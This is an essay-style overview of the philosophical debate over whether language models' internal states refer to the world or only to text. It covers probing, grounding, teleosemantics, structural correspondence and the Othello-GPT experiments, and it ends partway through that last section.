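# Do AI Systems Represent Truth About the World, or Only Within Their Own Computations?

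## What does it mean for an AI system's truths to be about a world?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. If asked whether the sentence "Paris is in France" is true, a language model will output "yes." Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what underlies that answer. On one account, some state inside the model represents a fact about the city of Paris, and that state is correct because of where the city is. On the rival account, the model has encoded only that the sentence fits with many other sentences about Paris and France. No state inside it is about the city, and what is called truth in the model is a relation among texts, or among the numbers that the machine uses in place of texts.

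A system's answers alone rarely show whether it tracks text or the world. Text about where Paris is is mostly accurate, so a system that tracked the text and a system that tracked the city would agree. The difference shows where the text is wrong. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, cites a study of large text collections in which the myth that humans use 10 percent of their brains appeared substantially more often than the correct statement. A system that registers fit with text would lean towards the myth. A system with states about brains might do the same, having learned from the same text, but only this system would be making a mistake about brains, because the other has no states about them.

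A system's computational space consists of its internal states and formal objects, and the rules and statistical relations among them. The dispute is over whether anything the system treats as true is about something outside that space.

### Looking inside a language model

Training starts with next-word prediction. The model receives the opening of a passage, such as "The capital of France is", and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that followed, then adjusts the model's weights, its internal settings, to make that token slightly more probable. Training thus lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. This formula includes only tokens and their probabilities, not facts about France. Still, the most probable token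 after "The capital of France is" is "Paris", which is also the right answer, and *Language Without Propositions* grants, based on such cases, that statistical patterns often lead to accuracy. The article also calls this case too easy, because the whole sentence occurs word for word in the training text.

Developers then add post-training, which uses examples, human ratings and automatic checks to turn the predictor into an assistant. Some of those ratings and checks reward accuracy, so a finished chatbot has been trained partly for accuracy as well as for predicting the next token.

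The model turns input text into output probabilities layer by layer. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called activations. If the model represents anything about Paris while it processes the sentence, the activations should contain traces of that.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. She collects a few thousand of each, runs them through the model and saves the activation h that each produces at one layer. She then fits a linear probe, choosing a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. Finally, she tests the probe on statements she didn't use to fit it. If it classifies them well, the activations carry information that separates the two groups, and w gives a direction in the space of activations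 along which they separate (a "truth direction"). But the probe may have found something other than truth, such as familiarity, if the true statements in her collection also use more familiar word pairings.

A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers test this by steering. While the model runs, they replace h with h + αw, where the number α sets the size and sign of the push, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If a push towards "false" makes the model reject "Paris is in France", the direction w plays a part in producing the answer. But w might still stand for "true", "widely asserted", or "what an encyclopedia would print". All three apply to "Paris is in France", so it takes a further argument to show what the state is about.

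### Correspondence and coherence

What counts as a model getting truth right depends on what truth is. Correspondence theories hold that a claim is true when things are as the claim describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* quotes Bertrand Russell's formula of 1912, that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact" and false when there is none. An older version, which goes back to Plato, works through the parts of a sentence. "Theaetetus sits" is true when the person whom the name picks out is in the state that the verb ascribes to him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, definitions of this kind involve two relations: the subject term refers to an object, and the predicate corresponds to a property of that object. (They have no clear way to handle sentences with "if" or "or", a limit that Russell's version avoids.)

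Whether a sentence is about something and whether it is true are separate questions. "Paris is in Italy" is about Paris even though it is false. "Paris is in Texas" is false of the French capital but true of a smaller city with the same name, so we can't tell whether the sentence is true without knowing which city the speaker means. On a correspondence theory, a model gets "Paris is in France" right only if it has an internal state that is about the French capital and places that city where it actually is. On this view, agreement among texts can't make the model right, though it may be excellent evidence that it is.

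Coherence theories hold that a proposition is true when it fits with a specified set of other propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* lists several candidates for that set, ranging from the largest consistent set that actual people now believe, through what people would believe at some limit of inquiry, to what an omniscient being would believe. What a model learns from training on much of human writing is fairly close to what people now believe, and a good deal further from what they would believe at the limit of inquiry.

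*Language Without Propositions* gives a reason to doubt that a model tracking only "fit with other text" has truth even in the coherence theorist's sense. Coherence theorists mean logical compatibility among propositions, whereas next-word prediction rewards fit among tokens. A sentence can sound exactly like its neighbors and still contradict them. A model that registered only textual fit would therefore fall short of truth on both the coherence and correspondence theories.

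Russell objected to the coherence theory of truth on the grounds that a novel can be consistent throughout without being true. A language model's training text contains many novels, and "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" fits with an enormous body of writing. A coherence theorist can reply that the wider body also includes plenty of statements that Holmes is a fictional character, so coherence with a large enough set of statements does separate fact from fiction. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain why the wider set deserves trust. The natural answer is that some of the people who wrote it had observed the world. According to *Language Without Propositions*, the prevailing view among philosophers is that coherence is necessary but not sufficient for truth, which also needs some "answerability to the world". Susan Haack's theory of knowledge, for instance, requires that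 beliefs both cohere and rest on experience.

### Harnad's dictionary

The worry that a machine might manipulate symbols without connecting them to what they stand for is much older than language models. Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1987 and set it out in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was writing about symbol systems, which are programs that combine tokens of arbitrary shape by explicit rules based only on those shapes. People can interpret such a system as describing objects and states of affairs, but that interpretation plays no part in how the system runs. Harnad called it "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like the meaning of the print in a book. The problem is how the meaning could belong to the system itself.

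Harnad's example was a person trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unknown string of characters using others, so the learner can go from entry to entry forever without finding out what any of them means. Harnad considered this difficult but possible, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something very similar by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought that learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone would be impossible, and that this was closer to the position of a purely symbolic model of the mind.

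Defenders of symbolic AI, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that the symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that making this connection is nearly the whole problem. If every entry in the dictionary were already connected to the world in the right way, the learner would hardly need the definitions. He proposed building up from the senses. A system would keep analog copies of the shapes that horses project onto its sensors, which would let it tell one view from another. It would then filter these copies down to the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" would name the resulting category, and longer descriptions would combine names already grounded in the senses.

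The argument applies to language models less clearly than its frequent citation suggests. Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he proposed them as the mechanism that could tie names to sensory input. A text-only language model is a neural network, but it receives only text, with no sensory input. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise Harnad's question again for the lists of numbers in such networks, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats text as ungrounded in the same way as symbols. Unlike a dictionary, which holds definitions, training text also includes timetables, quarrels, weather records and eyewitness reports, whose patterns partly reflect the things people were writing about. This difference could matter, but whether it is enough for a model's words to refer to those things depends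 on what reference requires.

### A world made of records

SHRDLU, an early program, shows what truth means when the world a system describes exists almost entirely inside the computer. Winograd built it at MIT and described it in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971). It held typed conversations in English about toy blocks, pyramids and a box on a table, and the user gave orders to a robot with one arm and an eye. The robot and its toys existed only as a display on a screen and as records in a database. The record (#SUPPORT :TABLE :B6) put a red block, :B6, on the table. A green block, :B7, rested on :B6, and the program could follow the chain of support to work out that :B7 was also on the table. To answer a yes-or-no question, the program searched for a matching record or tried to derive one, then returned T for true or NIL for false.

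When the robot moved a block, a routine replaced the old support record with a new one. Winograd suggested thinking of the database as the "state of the world", which was almost literally true for the blocks. "The block is on the table" was true when the database held a record of it, and no block existed outside the database that the record could misdescribe. The program's ignorance also depended on its records and rules. In the annotated conversation in *Winograd's SHRDLU*, the user asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, and the program replies "I don't know" because it has failed to find an example.

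Winograd knew that this arrangement made his task easier. His rule for support counted an object as resting on whatever lay directly beneath its center of gravity, so it treated a simple bridge, with empty space under its middle, as resting on nothing. The rule could do no harm on the screen, but he wrote that the program would need a much more general idea of support for a real robot. SHRDLU's database also held rules about something outside the simulation, the user's likes, which it took from the user's own statements. If a user who detested pyramids typed that he liked them, the resulting rule was false, and the program could not detect the error.

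Paris, like the user's tastes, differs from :B6 in that it exists independently of any record of it. Deleting the support record would mean the block was no longer on the table, but Paris would still be in France if every atlas were burned. Paris has a past that began before anyone wrote about it. SHRDLU could answer questions about earlier events too, but those events were stored moves in the same simulated scene. Paris also keeps changing after people write about it. When a mayor leaves office, sentences that were true yesterday become false without anyone editing them. And most of what happens in Paris leaves no record. The number of people who crossed the Pont Neuf on the morning of 3 March 1911 was odd or even whether or not anyone counted.

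Like SHRDLU, a language model has no access to Paris, but its text comes from people who did. The Universe of Discourse (2026), a personal blog, compares the two and concludes that the newer system does have a model of things like trading, property and water pistols, "or at least of how we talk about such things". The disagreement over "Paris is in France" is about whether a language model has a model of Paris and France or only of how we talk about them.

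### Reference, structure and answerability

Talk of a system's states being "about the world" runs together three questions.

- Reference: do the states pick out particular things, so that one of them concerns Paris in France and not Paris in Texas, or nothing at all?
- Structure: does the arrangement of the states match the arrangement of the things, so that someone could read off from them that Paris lies north of Lyon?
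- Answerability: does the system let the world settle what is true, so that it gives up a claim when things turn out otherwise, even if text and the rest of its own states support the claim?

A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose a carpenter who has never heard of SHRDLU happens to arrange real blocks on a table exactly as its records describe. The records match the blocks in structure but don't refer to them, since only luck connects the two. Now suppose instead that a technician copies the positions of real blocks into the database, giving each block its own name, and makes several errors. It is then plausible that :B6 refers to a particular block and that several records about it are false, which would be reference with faulty structure. She corrects the errors and goes home, and for an afternoon every answer SHRDLU gives is right. Then a child knocks the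 block to the floor. The record and SHRDLU's answer stay the same, because even when the answers were right, they did not respond to changes on the table.

If a camera updated the records whenever a block moved, the system would be partly answerable to the world. It would not be fully answerable, because Winograd's rule would still make it treat bridges as unsupported, whatever the camera recorded. By contrast, the temperature of the room determines a thermostat's state, so the thermostat answers to the world in a thin sense, but a switch that is either on or off has almost no structure that could match anything.

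Methods for looking inside language models help more with some of these questions than with others. Recovering the relative positions of cities from a model's activations with a probe is evidence about structure, and steering adds evidence that the model uses that structure. Without a theory of reference, neither method shows that the positions are those of actual cities. Answerability requires a different test, in which the text disagrees with the world and the system has some way to detect the disagreement.

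### Having a claim in mind and knowing whether it holds

*Language Without Propositions* distinguishes the truth representation problem from the truth source problem. A system has the first if it contains nothing that could be true or false, only words and their associations. It has the second if it has no reliable source of information about which claims are true. Solving one does not solve the other. Anyone can understand the claim that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but nobody can check it. A program that stores only word frequencies would not learn any facts from a flawless encyclopedia. SHRDLU had neither problem with its blocks, because Winograd gave it a format for claims and then supplied the true ones himself.

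The article argues that present language models have the representation problem, and that this is the main reason they make up facts. It holds that meaning in these models belongs to tokens, whereas truth belongs to whole propositions. As part of its evidence, it cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model that gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia" so that it produced "Windhoek". The edit also lowered the probability of "Moscow" as the capital of Russia. The article reasons that if the model stored the claim about Namibia separately, correcting it would not have affected the answer about Russia.

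That inference depends on a demanding definition. The article counts something as a proposition only if it is a discrete unit with a truth value or probability, if it can be found and changed independently of others, and if training or some other link ties it to a checkable state of affairs. SHRDLU's records easily meet the independence requirement, but human beliefs may well not, since people who learn one new fact often get confused about related ones. The article also reports that probing studies have found directions in activations associated with factual content, and it accepts that models do hold propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors. Its evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its thesis, namely that models lack tidy, separately editable representations of facts. Models may still have messier representations, which probes and steering are suited to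 looking for.

Even if that search succeeded completely, the source problem would remain. A model could have an unmistakable internal marker for "true" and still attach it to the false claim that people use only a tenth of their brains.

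## Can a system trained only on text refer to things in the world?

### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a system trained only on text cannot refer to things in the world. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at noticing patterns and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers A in B's place, sending whatever B would most probably have sent. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) spells out the intuition that A uses "coconut" to refer to coconuts, whereas the octopus has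 no way to connect that signal with the fruit, however sensible its replies look. According to Bender and Koller, a language model trained only on text is in the same position as the octopus.

The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows.

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (marks, sounds, bytes) and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
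2. The octopus receives only form, and so does a language model in training.
3. Form alone, in any quantity, does not reveal how it relates to things outside language.
4. So neither the octopus nor the model can learn what its words mean.

Bender and Koller also predicted that A would notice the switch when asking about something concrete and unfamiliar, such as how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that current models often give plausible answers to such questions, and it retells the story with castaways who may never notice. The argument survives because it concerns what the signals are about, not how useful they are. But failure on such questions would have been visible evidence that the octopus lacked something, and without that evidence the argument now rests entirely on its premises.

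Bender and Koller mainly asked whether a model understands language, which for them includes grasping what speakers intend. Even if the octopus understands nothing, some state inside it might still represent coconuts. Most of the replies relevant to "Paris is in France" are about this narrower question of representation.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the premise that meaning must be a relation to something outside language. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they apply conceptual role semantics, a theory associated with the philosopher Gilbert Harman, to language models. On this theory, a concept's meaning lies in its connections with other concepts. Understanding "bachelor" largely means being ready to infer "unmarried" and "male" from it. An octopus that had listened long enough could learn many such connections,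 such as that coconuts grow on palms, that they fall, and that people eat them.

This may be a good account of meaning, but it does little to explain reference. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, places Piantadosi and Hill among those who credit models with inferential semantics (relations between pieces of text) but not referential semantics (relations between text and the world). *The Vector Grounding Problem* accepts that inferential role may be enough for words like "and", whose meaning arguably consists entirely of the inferences they license, but it is not enough for "Paris". If a distant planet had a city that its inhabitants described exactly as we describe Paris, their word would have the same role as ours but refer to a different city. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the same point by imagining a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but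 has a different chemical composition. He argued that the inhabitants' word "water" does not refer to H₂O.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also questions whether conceptual role theory applies to language models at all. In people, it argues, conceptual roles involve pre-existing non-linguistic representations of external properties, and a text-only model starts with none. It allows that a model might, through prediction alone, develop internal representations that track aspects of the world. If so, the tracking would establish reference, and conceptual roles would matter for reference only as a means to that tracking.

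### Reference through a speech community

People refer to Aristotle although he died more than 2,300 years ago. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke explains this by a chain of speakers. People who knew Aristotle called him by a name, and others picked it up and passed it on, through translations and changes of spelling, to the present day. This chain fixes whom the name refers to, so the speaker's beliefs don't have to identify the right person. If a student's only belief about Aristotle is that he wrote the *Republic*, that is a false belief about Aristotle, not a true one about Plato. Putnam extended the idea to words for kinds of things. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because others in the community can tell them apart.

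Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this to language models. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) summarizes their view as holding that a model's inputs are more than bare strings because they have "natural histories of referential use". On this view, the octopus receives more than form, since the signals on the cable are English words that A and B already use to refer to coconuts. Koch (2025) builds on Kripke to argue that names and some related terms in a model's output can inherit their reference from the training text. "Paris" in a chatbot's answer would then refer to the French capital for much the same reason that it does in a schoolchild's essay.

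Kripke added that a person who receives a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. It is far from clear that a language model intends anything. A defender of inherited reference can reply that intention matters in people because it keeps their use of a name consistent with other people's, and that training does the same for a model. Training does keep a model's use of "Paris" close to that of human writers, but whether this can substitute for an intention depends on what reference requires.

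Baggio and Murphy (2024) answered Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, the view that meaning depends on what goes on inside the user of a language. In Søgaard's classification, they grant models inferential semantics but not reference. Internalists object that a chain of other people's uses can establish what a word refers to in English, but not whether a particular system has anything in mind when it produces that word. Taken strictly, this objection also casts doubt on whether ordinary speakers refer, since a student's few muddled beliefs about Aristotle would hardly single him out.

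Ambiguous names strengthen the objection. Chains of use lead back from "Paris" to both the French capital and the city in Texas. When a person says "Paris has a good rodeo", something about the speaker makes the utterance concern the city in Texas. If a model's output concerns only one of the cities, something about the model on that occasion must explain why, and the obvious candidate is its activations. Rhee raises a related objection that history alone doesn't explain what internal organization lets inherited reference guide a model's behavior.

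Whether a system's words refer to things is also a separate question from whether its internal states do. The word "Paris" in a printed atlas refers to Paris, but the atlas has no internal state about anything. Søgaard quotes Lederman and Mahowald (2024), who hold that a model's new text can be "derivatively meaningful" because the model copies tokens from meaningful text and assembles them in ways sensitive to what makes text intelligible. Mandelkern and Linzen could therefore be right about a chatbot's words even if its activations are not about anything.

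### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière take up the question about internal states in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which first circulated in 2023 and appeared in the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. Part of the difficulty, they argue, is that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different connections. For a system's representation of the word "dog", these are:

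- **referential grounding**, a connection to dogs themselves;
- **sensorimotor grounding**, a connection to a sensory or motor representation, such as a stored image of a dog;
- **relational grounding**, a connection to other words, such as "pet" and "furry";
- **communicative grounding**, the adjustment by which two speakers come to use "dog" in the same way;
- **epistemic grounding**, a connection to a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

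They single out referential grounding because the other kinds of grounding link one representation to another. A stored image of a dog is also an internal state, so we still need to explain what makes it about dogs, just as we did for the word. The same is true of a database entry or what another speaker has in mind. On their account, Harnad's proposal to build up from sensory copies of horses therefore doesn't solve his own problem unless something further connects those copies to horses.

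They use teleosemantics to explain that further connection. Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function, and that its function depends on its history. The account they give has two conditions.

The state must first carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. A text-only model has no direct contact with dogs, but dogs affected the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with enriched uranium, which most people have never been near but can think and talk about because they learned of it from others. Williams is more doubtful, since people constantly write about what is absent, past, future or invented. An occurrence of "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This problem is serious if the information has to come from single occurrences, but less serious if it lies in patterns across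 a great deal of text, where many writers independently report that coconuts fall from palms. *The Vector Grounding Problem* mostly locates the information in such patterns.

Something can carry information about the world without representing it. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but nothing about the tree makes a misleading ring a mistake. The second condition is therefore that a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying the information for the system's own use. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges for the same kind of reason. In the Kanizsa triangle, an optical illusion, those neurons respond where there is no edge, and this counts as an error because of the function their history gave them.

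### What human ratings select for

Next-word prediction doesn't obviously meet the second condition. Its standard of success is textual, since the right token is whichever one came next. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a different standard in post-training, and they work through a simplified case using a method called direct preference optimization. Judges compare pairs of answers and mark the one that contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. For a question x with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, the training program lowers

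−log σ( β [ log( p(y₁|x) / p₀(y₁|x) ) − log( p(y₂|x) / p₀(y₂|x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Lowering this quantity makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable, relative to their starting probabilities.

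This training preserves internal states that help produce accurate answers and weakens those that produce falsehoods. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the surviving states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, because their success depended on the answers matching the facts. Like the edge detector in the illusion, a state with this function can misrepresent the world, and it does so when it leads to a false answer.

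On this account, a system doesn't need images or a body to refer to things in the world. A camera or a robot arm would help only if training also selected internal states for the information they carried about the things the system saw or handled.

They argue more tentatively that next-word prediction can sometimes be enough. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model with limited capacity may predict better by tracking the situation than by memorizing sentences. They confine this claim to limited domains and contexts, with board games as the clearest case.

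Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" such as fine-tuning could decide whether a model's states are about anything, given that fine-tuning isn't what made models impressive. The reply is that how impressive a model is has little to do with whether its states are about anything. Many simple animals have internal states that represent things, and a complicated system can produce impressive output without such states. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is no evidence of understanding. Grounding affects what counts as a mistake. If a model's state is about Paris, a wrong answer about Paris misrepresents the city, whereas the same answer may contain no mistake if the state is about text.

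### The height of the Eiffel Tower

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, accepts the teleosemantic framework but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that current models have trouble meeting the condition about selection history. According to the paper, the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words appear together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards the human beliefs expressed in text and ratings.

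In March 2022 a helicopter lifted a new antenna onto the top of the Eiffel Tower, raising its height from 324 meters to 330. Suppose that a rater working from memory compared the answers "324 meters" and "330 meters" the following week. She would have preferred 324, as she would have before the change, and training would have made that answer more probable. Telling her about the antenna would have switched the reward to 330, with no further change to the tower. In both cases the reward follows what she believes. The formula above includes only the two answers and which one won, not the tower. If a state's function is whatever explains why selection kept it, the rater's belief looks like a better explanation than the tower's height.

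This result depends on her working from memory. Suppose instead that she looks up the height on a page that the tower's operators update whenever the height changes. If the antenna had been a meter longer, she would have rewarded a different answer. Her belief still comes between the tower and the reward, but now it varies with the tower's height. Similarly, light comes between edges and the visual cortex, but we don't conclude from this that the cortex represents only light.

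Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar question, whether the state that makes a frog snap its tongue at small dark moving things represents flies or just small dark moving things. One reason to say it represents flies is that frogs went hungry when what they caught wasn't food. A model isn't penalized in this way for repeating a mistake that all its raters share, because those raters decide the reward. This supports the conclusion about human beliefs in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* wherever ratings merely record opinion. But some raters check the facts, and some post-training replaces raters with an automatic test, such as whether a program runs, so the paper's conclusion is too broad to apply to fine-tuning in general.

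Its claim about pre-training is more convincing in the same example. Before the model receives any ratings, training preserves the states that lead it to output "324" because "324" came next in the text. If the tower were made taller but the text stayed the same, training would proceed exactly as before. The board games that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on avoid this difficulty because a complete and correct list of moves determines the position on the board, whereas text about towers can be out of date or wrong.

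One could also resist the paper's conclusion by deriving functions from the intentions of designers and users instead of from selection. A barometer's needle indicates air pressure because someone built it to do that, and developers who ask raters for accuracy presumably want states that track the facts. On this theory, a rater's mistake about the antenna would be a manufacturing fault. But the content of the model's states would then depend again on what people have in mind, which is close to Harnad's complaint.

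*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can deal competently with the world, at least where understanding is concerned, without having states directed at it. If that is right, a model's usefulness is poor evidence that it refers to things in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein, by contrast, hold that language models do represent the world, and they treat symbol grounding as one of several skeptical challenges to answer.

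### When likeness is enough

Perhaps a model's internal states represent things by resembling them in structure, as a map does. The states correspond in structure to a set of outside things when some mapping f assigns each state to a thing so that state a stands in relation R to state b exactly when f(a) stands in relation S to f(b). R and S can be different kinds of relation. For example, closeness between activations could correspond to closeness between cities or to similarity between colors.

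Williams describes evidence of the second sort from Abdou and colleagues (2021). They gave three language models prompts that mentioned colors such as violet, turquoise and olive. They then compared the resulting activations with the colors' coordinates in CIELAB, a standard system for describing colors in three dimensions. The match was modest but statistically significant. Similar colors tended to produce similar activations, even though the models had learned from text alone.

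Williams warns against concluding from this that the activations represent colors, because correspondences are easy to find. Any seven objects in a row correspond in order to the days of the week, but nobody thinks that seven parked cars represent Monday to Sunday. The match between activations and colors might be a coincidence. It might also be a by-product of the activations matching some other structure that itself matches the colors. The similarities among sentences about colors are an obvious candidate.

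On the view Williams examines, a correspondence becomes a representation when the system exploits it, meaning that the system uses it in a way that explains its success at some task. In the standard example, certain cells in a rat's hippocampus each respond to a particular place, and cells for neighboring places tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this network of cells to find the shortest path to a goal. It succeeds because the network's structure matches the layout of the surroundings, and a worse match would produce worse routes.

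Steering experiments can show whether a language model uses an arrangement of activations, but it is harder to show which arrangement of things outside the model explains its success. A rat's task is to reach food at a real location, whereas a text-only model's task is to produce text from text. If the model correctly answers that violet is closer to purple than to olive, a match between its activations and the colors would explain its success, but so would a match between its activations and what people write about the colors. Williams considers it a live empirical possibility that models meet the condition for real-world content, but holds that finding a correspondence is not enough to show that they do.

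### Søgaard's map of the positions

Søgaard sorts the published views by what each attributes to models and where each locates the source of reference, then adds his own.

| What models have | Source of reference | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | None | Bender and Koller |
| Inferential semantics only | None | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| Inferential and referential semantics | Internal structure that matches outside structure | Søgaard's earlier work |
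| Inferential and referential semantics | Chains of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| Inferential semantics, with reference for chatbots only | Feedback from people | *The Vector Grounding Problem* |
| Inferential and referential semantics | Both internal structure and chains of communication | Søgaard |

He thinks the first two rows are more similar than they look. Models draw inferences about text they have never seen, and most are too small to have memorized more than a fraction of their training data, so he suspects that people who say "all syntax" would accept inferential semantics if pressed.

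Søgaard's case for internal structure relies largely on translation. Researchers have matched the vectors that models produce for words in one language with those for words in another, and recovered a bilingual dictionary without giving the program any translated pairs. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inferential relations. But the match might reflect speakers of both languages writing about dogs and rivers in similar ways. Søgaard allows for this by distinguishing weak referential semantics, which connects words with some other representation of the world, from strong referential semantics, which connects them with the world itself. He claims empirical support for at least the weak kind, which by the standards of *The Vector Grounding Problem* still connects representations only with other representations.

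Søgaard objects to the view that only chatbots refer, because it treats identical models differently. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a pre-trained model unchanged because it was already optimal. On this view, the model now refers, but an identical copy that was never fine-tuned doesn't. Since people constantly copy and back up models, he expects absurd results. The objection no longer neatly fits the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which allows that pre-training can ground some states. But that version still accepts that one of two identical models can refer while the other doesn't, which Søgaard finds absurd. In its Swamp LLM case, a network's random starting weights by extraordinary coincidence exactly match those of a fully trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that this network's states are about nothing, because no selection gave them a function. They could explain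 ordinary backups more easily, since a file copied from a trained model owes its weights to that model's training, much as a newborn's heart owes its function to earlier hearts.

Søgaard holds that different words can get their reference in different ways. Color words may get it mainly from internal structure, since colors form a rich pattern of similarities, while proper names may get it mainly from chains of communication. This account of names fits the Aristotle case well, because hardly anything about the structure of people's beliefs singles him out.

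### Borrowed reference

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem, rather than solve it, by exploiting content that people have already grounded. Their framework treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it holds. For a person in situation h, with certain knowledge and a certain question, P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an idealized person could draw from reliable written content. P_AI(h) is the set that the person draws from a model's output. The output is sound when P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning that the model adds nothing the content doesn't support. A proposition in P_AI(h) but not in P_human(h) is a hallucination.

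This standard measures a model against the human record, not directly against the world. After the Eiffel Tower's height changed from 324 to 330 meters, but before any reference work was updated, the claim that it was 324 meters tall would have been sound but false. A lucky guess of 330 would have been true but still a hallucination. The framework gives people a separate link to the world, an arrow representing experience, but the model's route has no such arrow.

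Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models depend completely on other people's contact with the world. In a 2026 Brains Blog post discussing *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they call this a substantial difference from the biological case. The disagreement is over whether a system can refer to things if it borrows all its reference from people. People who talk about Aristotle also borrow their reference to him, and nobody says they fail to refer to him. But they can also point at things in front of them, so they don't borrow all their reference as a text-only system does.

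Rhee tries to describe borrowed reference on its own terms. He objects to the image of a word "hooking onto" an object, which suggests a single link between one word and one thing. He proposes instead a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, uses and habits of correction through which people converge on the same thing. He argues that we judge that another speaker is talking about Paris by observing whether she distinguishes it from Paris, Texas, accepts corrections and can carry on the conversation. People can also draw on memories and perceptions, while a model has only the traces that such profiles leave in language, which training converts into relations among numbers. Rhee calls the result derivative reference, and he cites features inside models that respond to particular entities as indirect evidence for it.

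Rhee's account improves on a bare chain of use because it gives the model's internal organization a role in determining reference. It explains how a model in a conversation about rodeos could use "Paris" to refer to the one in Texas. The account is weaker against a determined skeptic. Bender and Koller's octopus could pass every public test of this sort over the telegraph, and they would still deny that it meant coconuts. Rhee would have to reply that the octopus's profile descends from people who handled coconuts, which again relies on the chain of use.

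### Disputes about models and disputes about reference

If two philosophers agreed on every fact about a model, including its weights, its training text, how each rater reached each verdict, and the effect of every steering experiment, several of these disputes would be largely settled. They would know whether the states behind "330 meters" had survived because raters checked the tower's height or remembered it. They would also know whether the model used its arrangement of colors or cities, and how closely its success followed errors in the text. Bender and Koller's prediction about the catapult concerned facts like these, so later models could provide evidence against it.

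Philosophers could still disagree about whether a chain of use needs an intention at every link, or whether conceptual role counts as meaning. They could agree with Floridi and colleagues that all of a model's contact with the world runs through people, but disagree about whether the model still refers to anything. Swamp LLM has the same weights as the trained model and would produce the same output probabilities for every prompt, so no one could tell the two apart by probing, steering or talking to them. Anyone who says that only one of them refers to Paris is relying on a theory of reference.

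## Do models trained on sequences represent the situation behind them?

Researchers can test whether a model's internal states share the structure of a situation without first settling what those states refer to. They need a situation whose exact state they know at every moment, a written record of it, and a network trained only on that record. The best-known experiments use the board game Othello. They test for a world model, a term that *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses for an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the state of the process that generated the data.

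### Move lists without a board

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center, which are occupied from the start. They gave the network no explicit information about the grid of squares, the two colors, or the flipping of discs. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games generated by a program that chose legal moves at random.

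The version trained on random games chose an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01 percent of the time. The version trained on championship games did so 5.17 percent of the time, and an untrained network did so 93.29 percent of the time. To check whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

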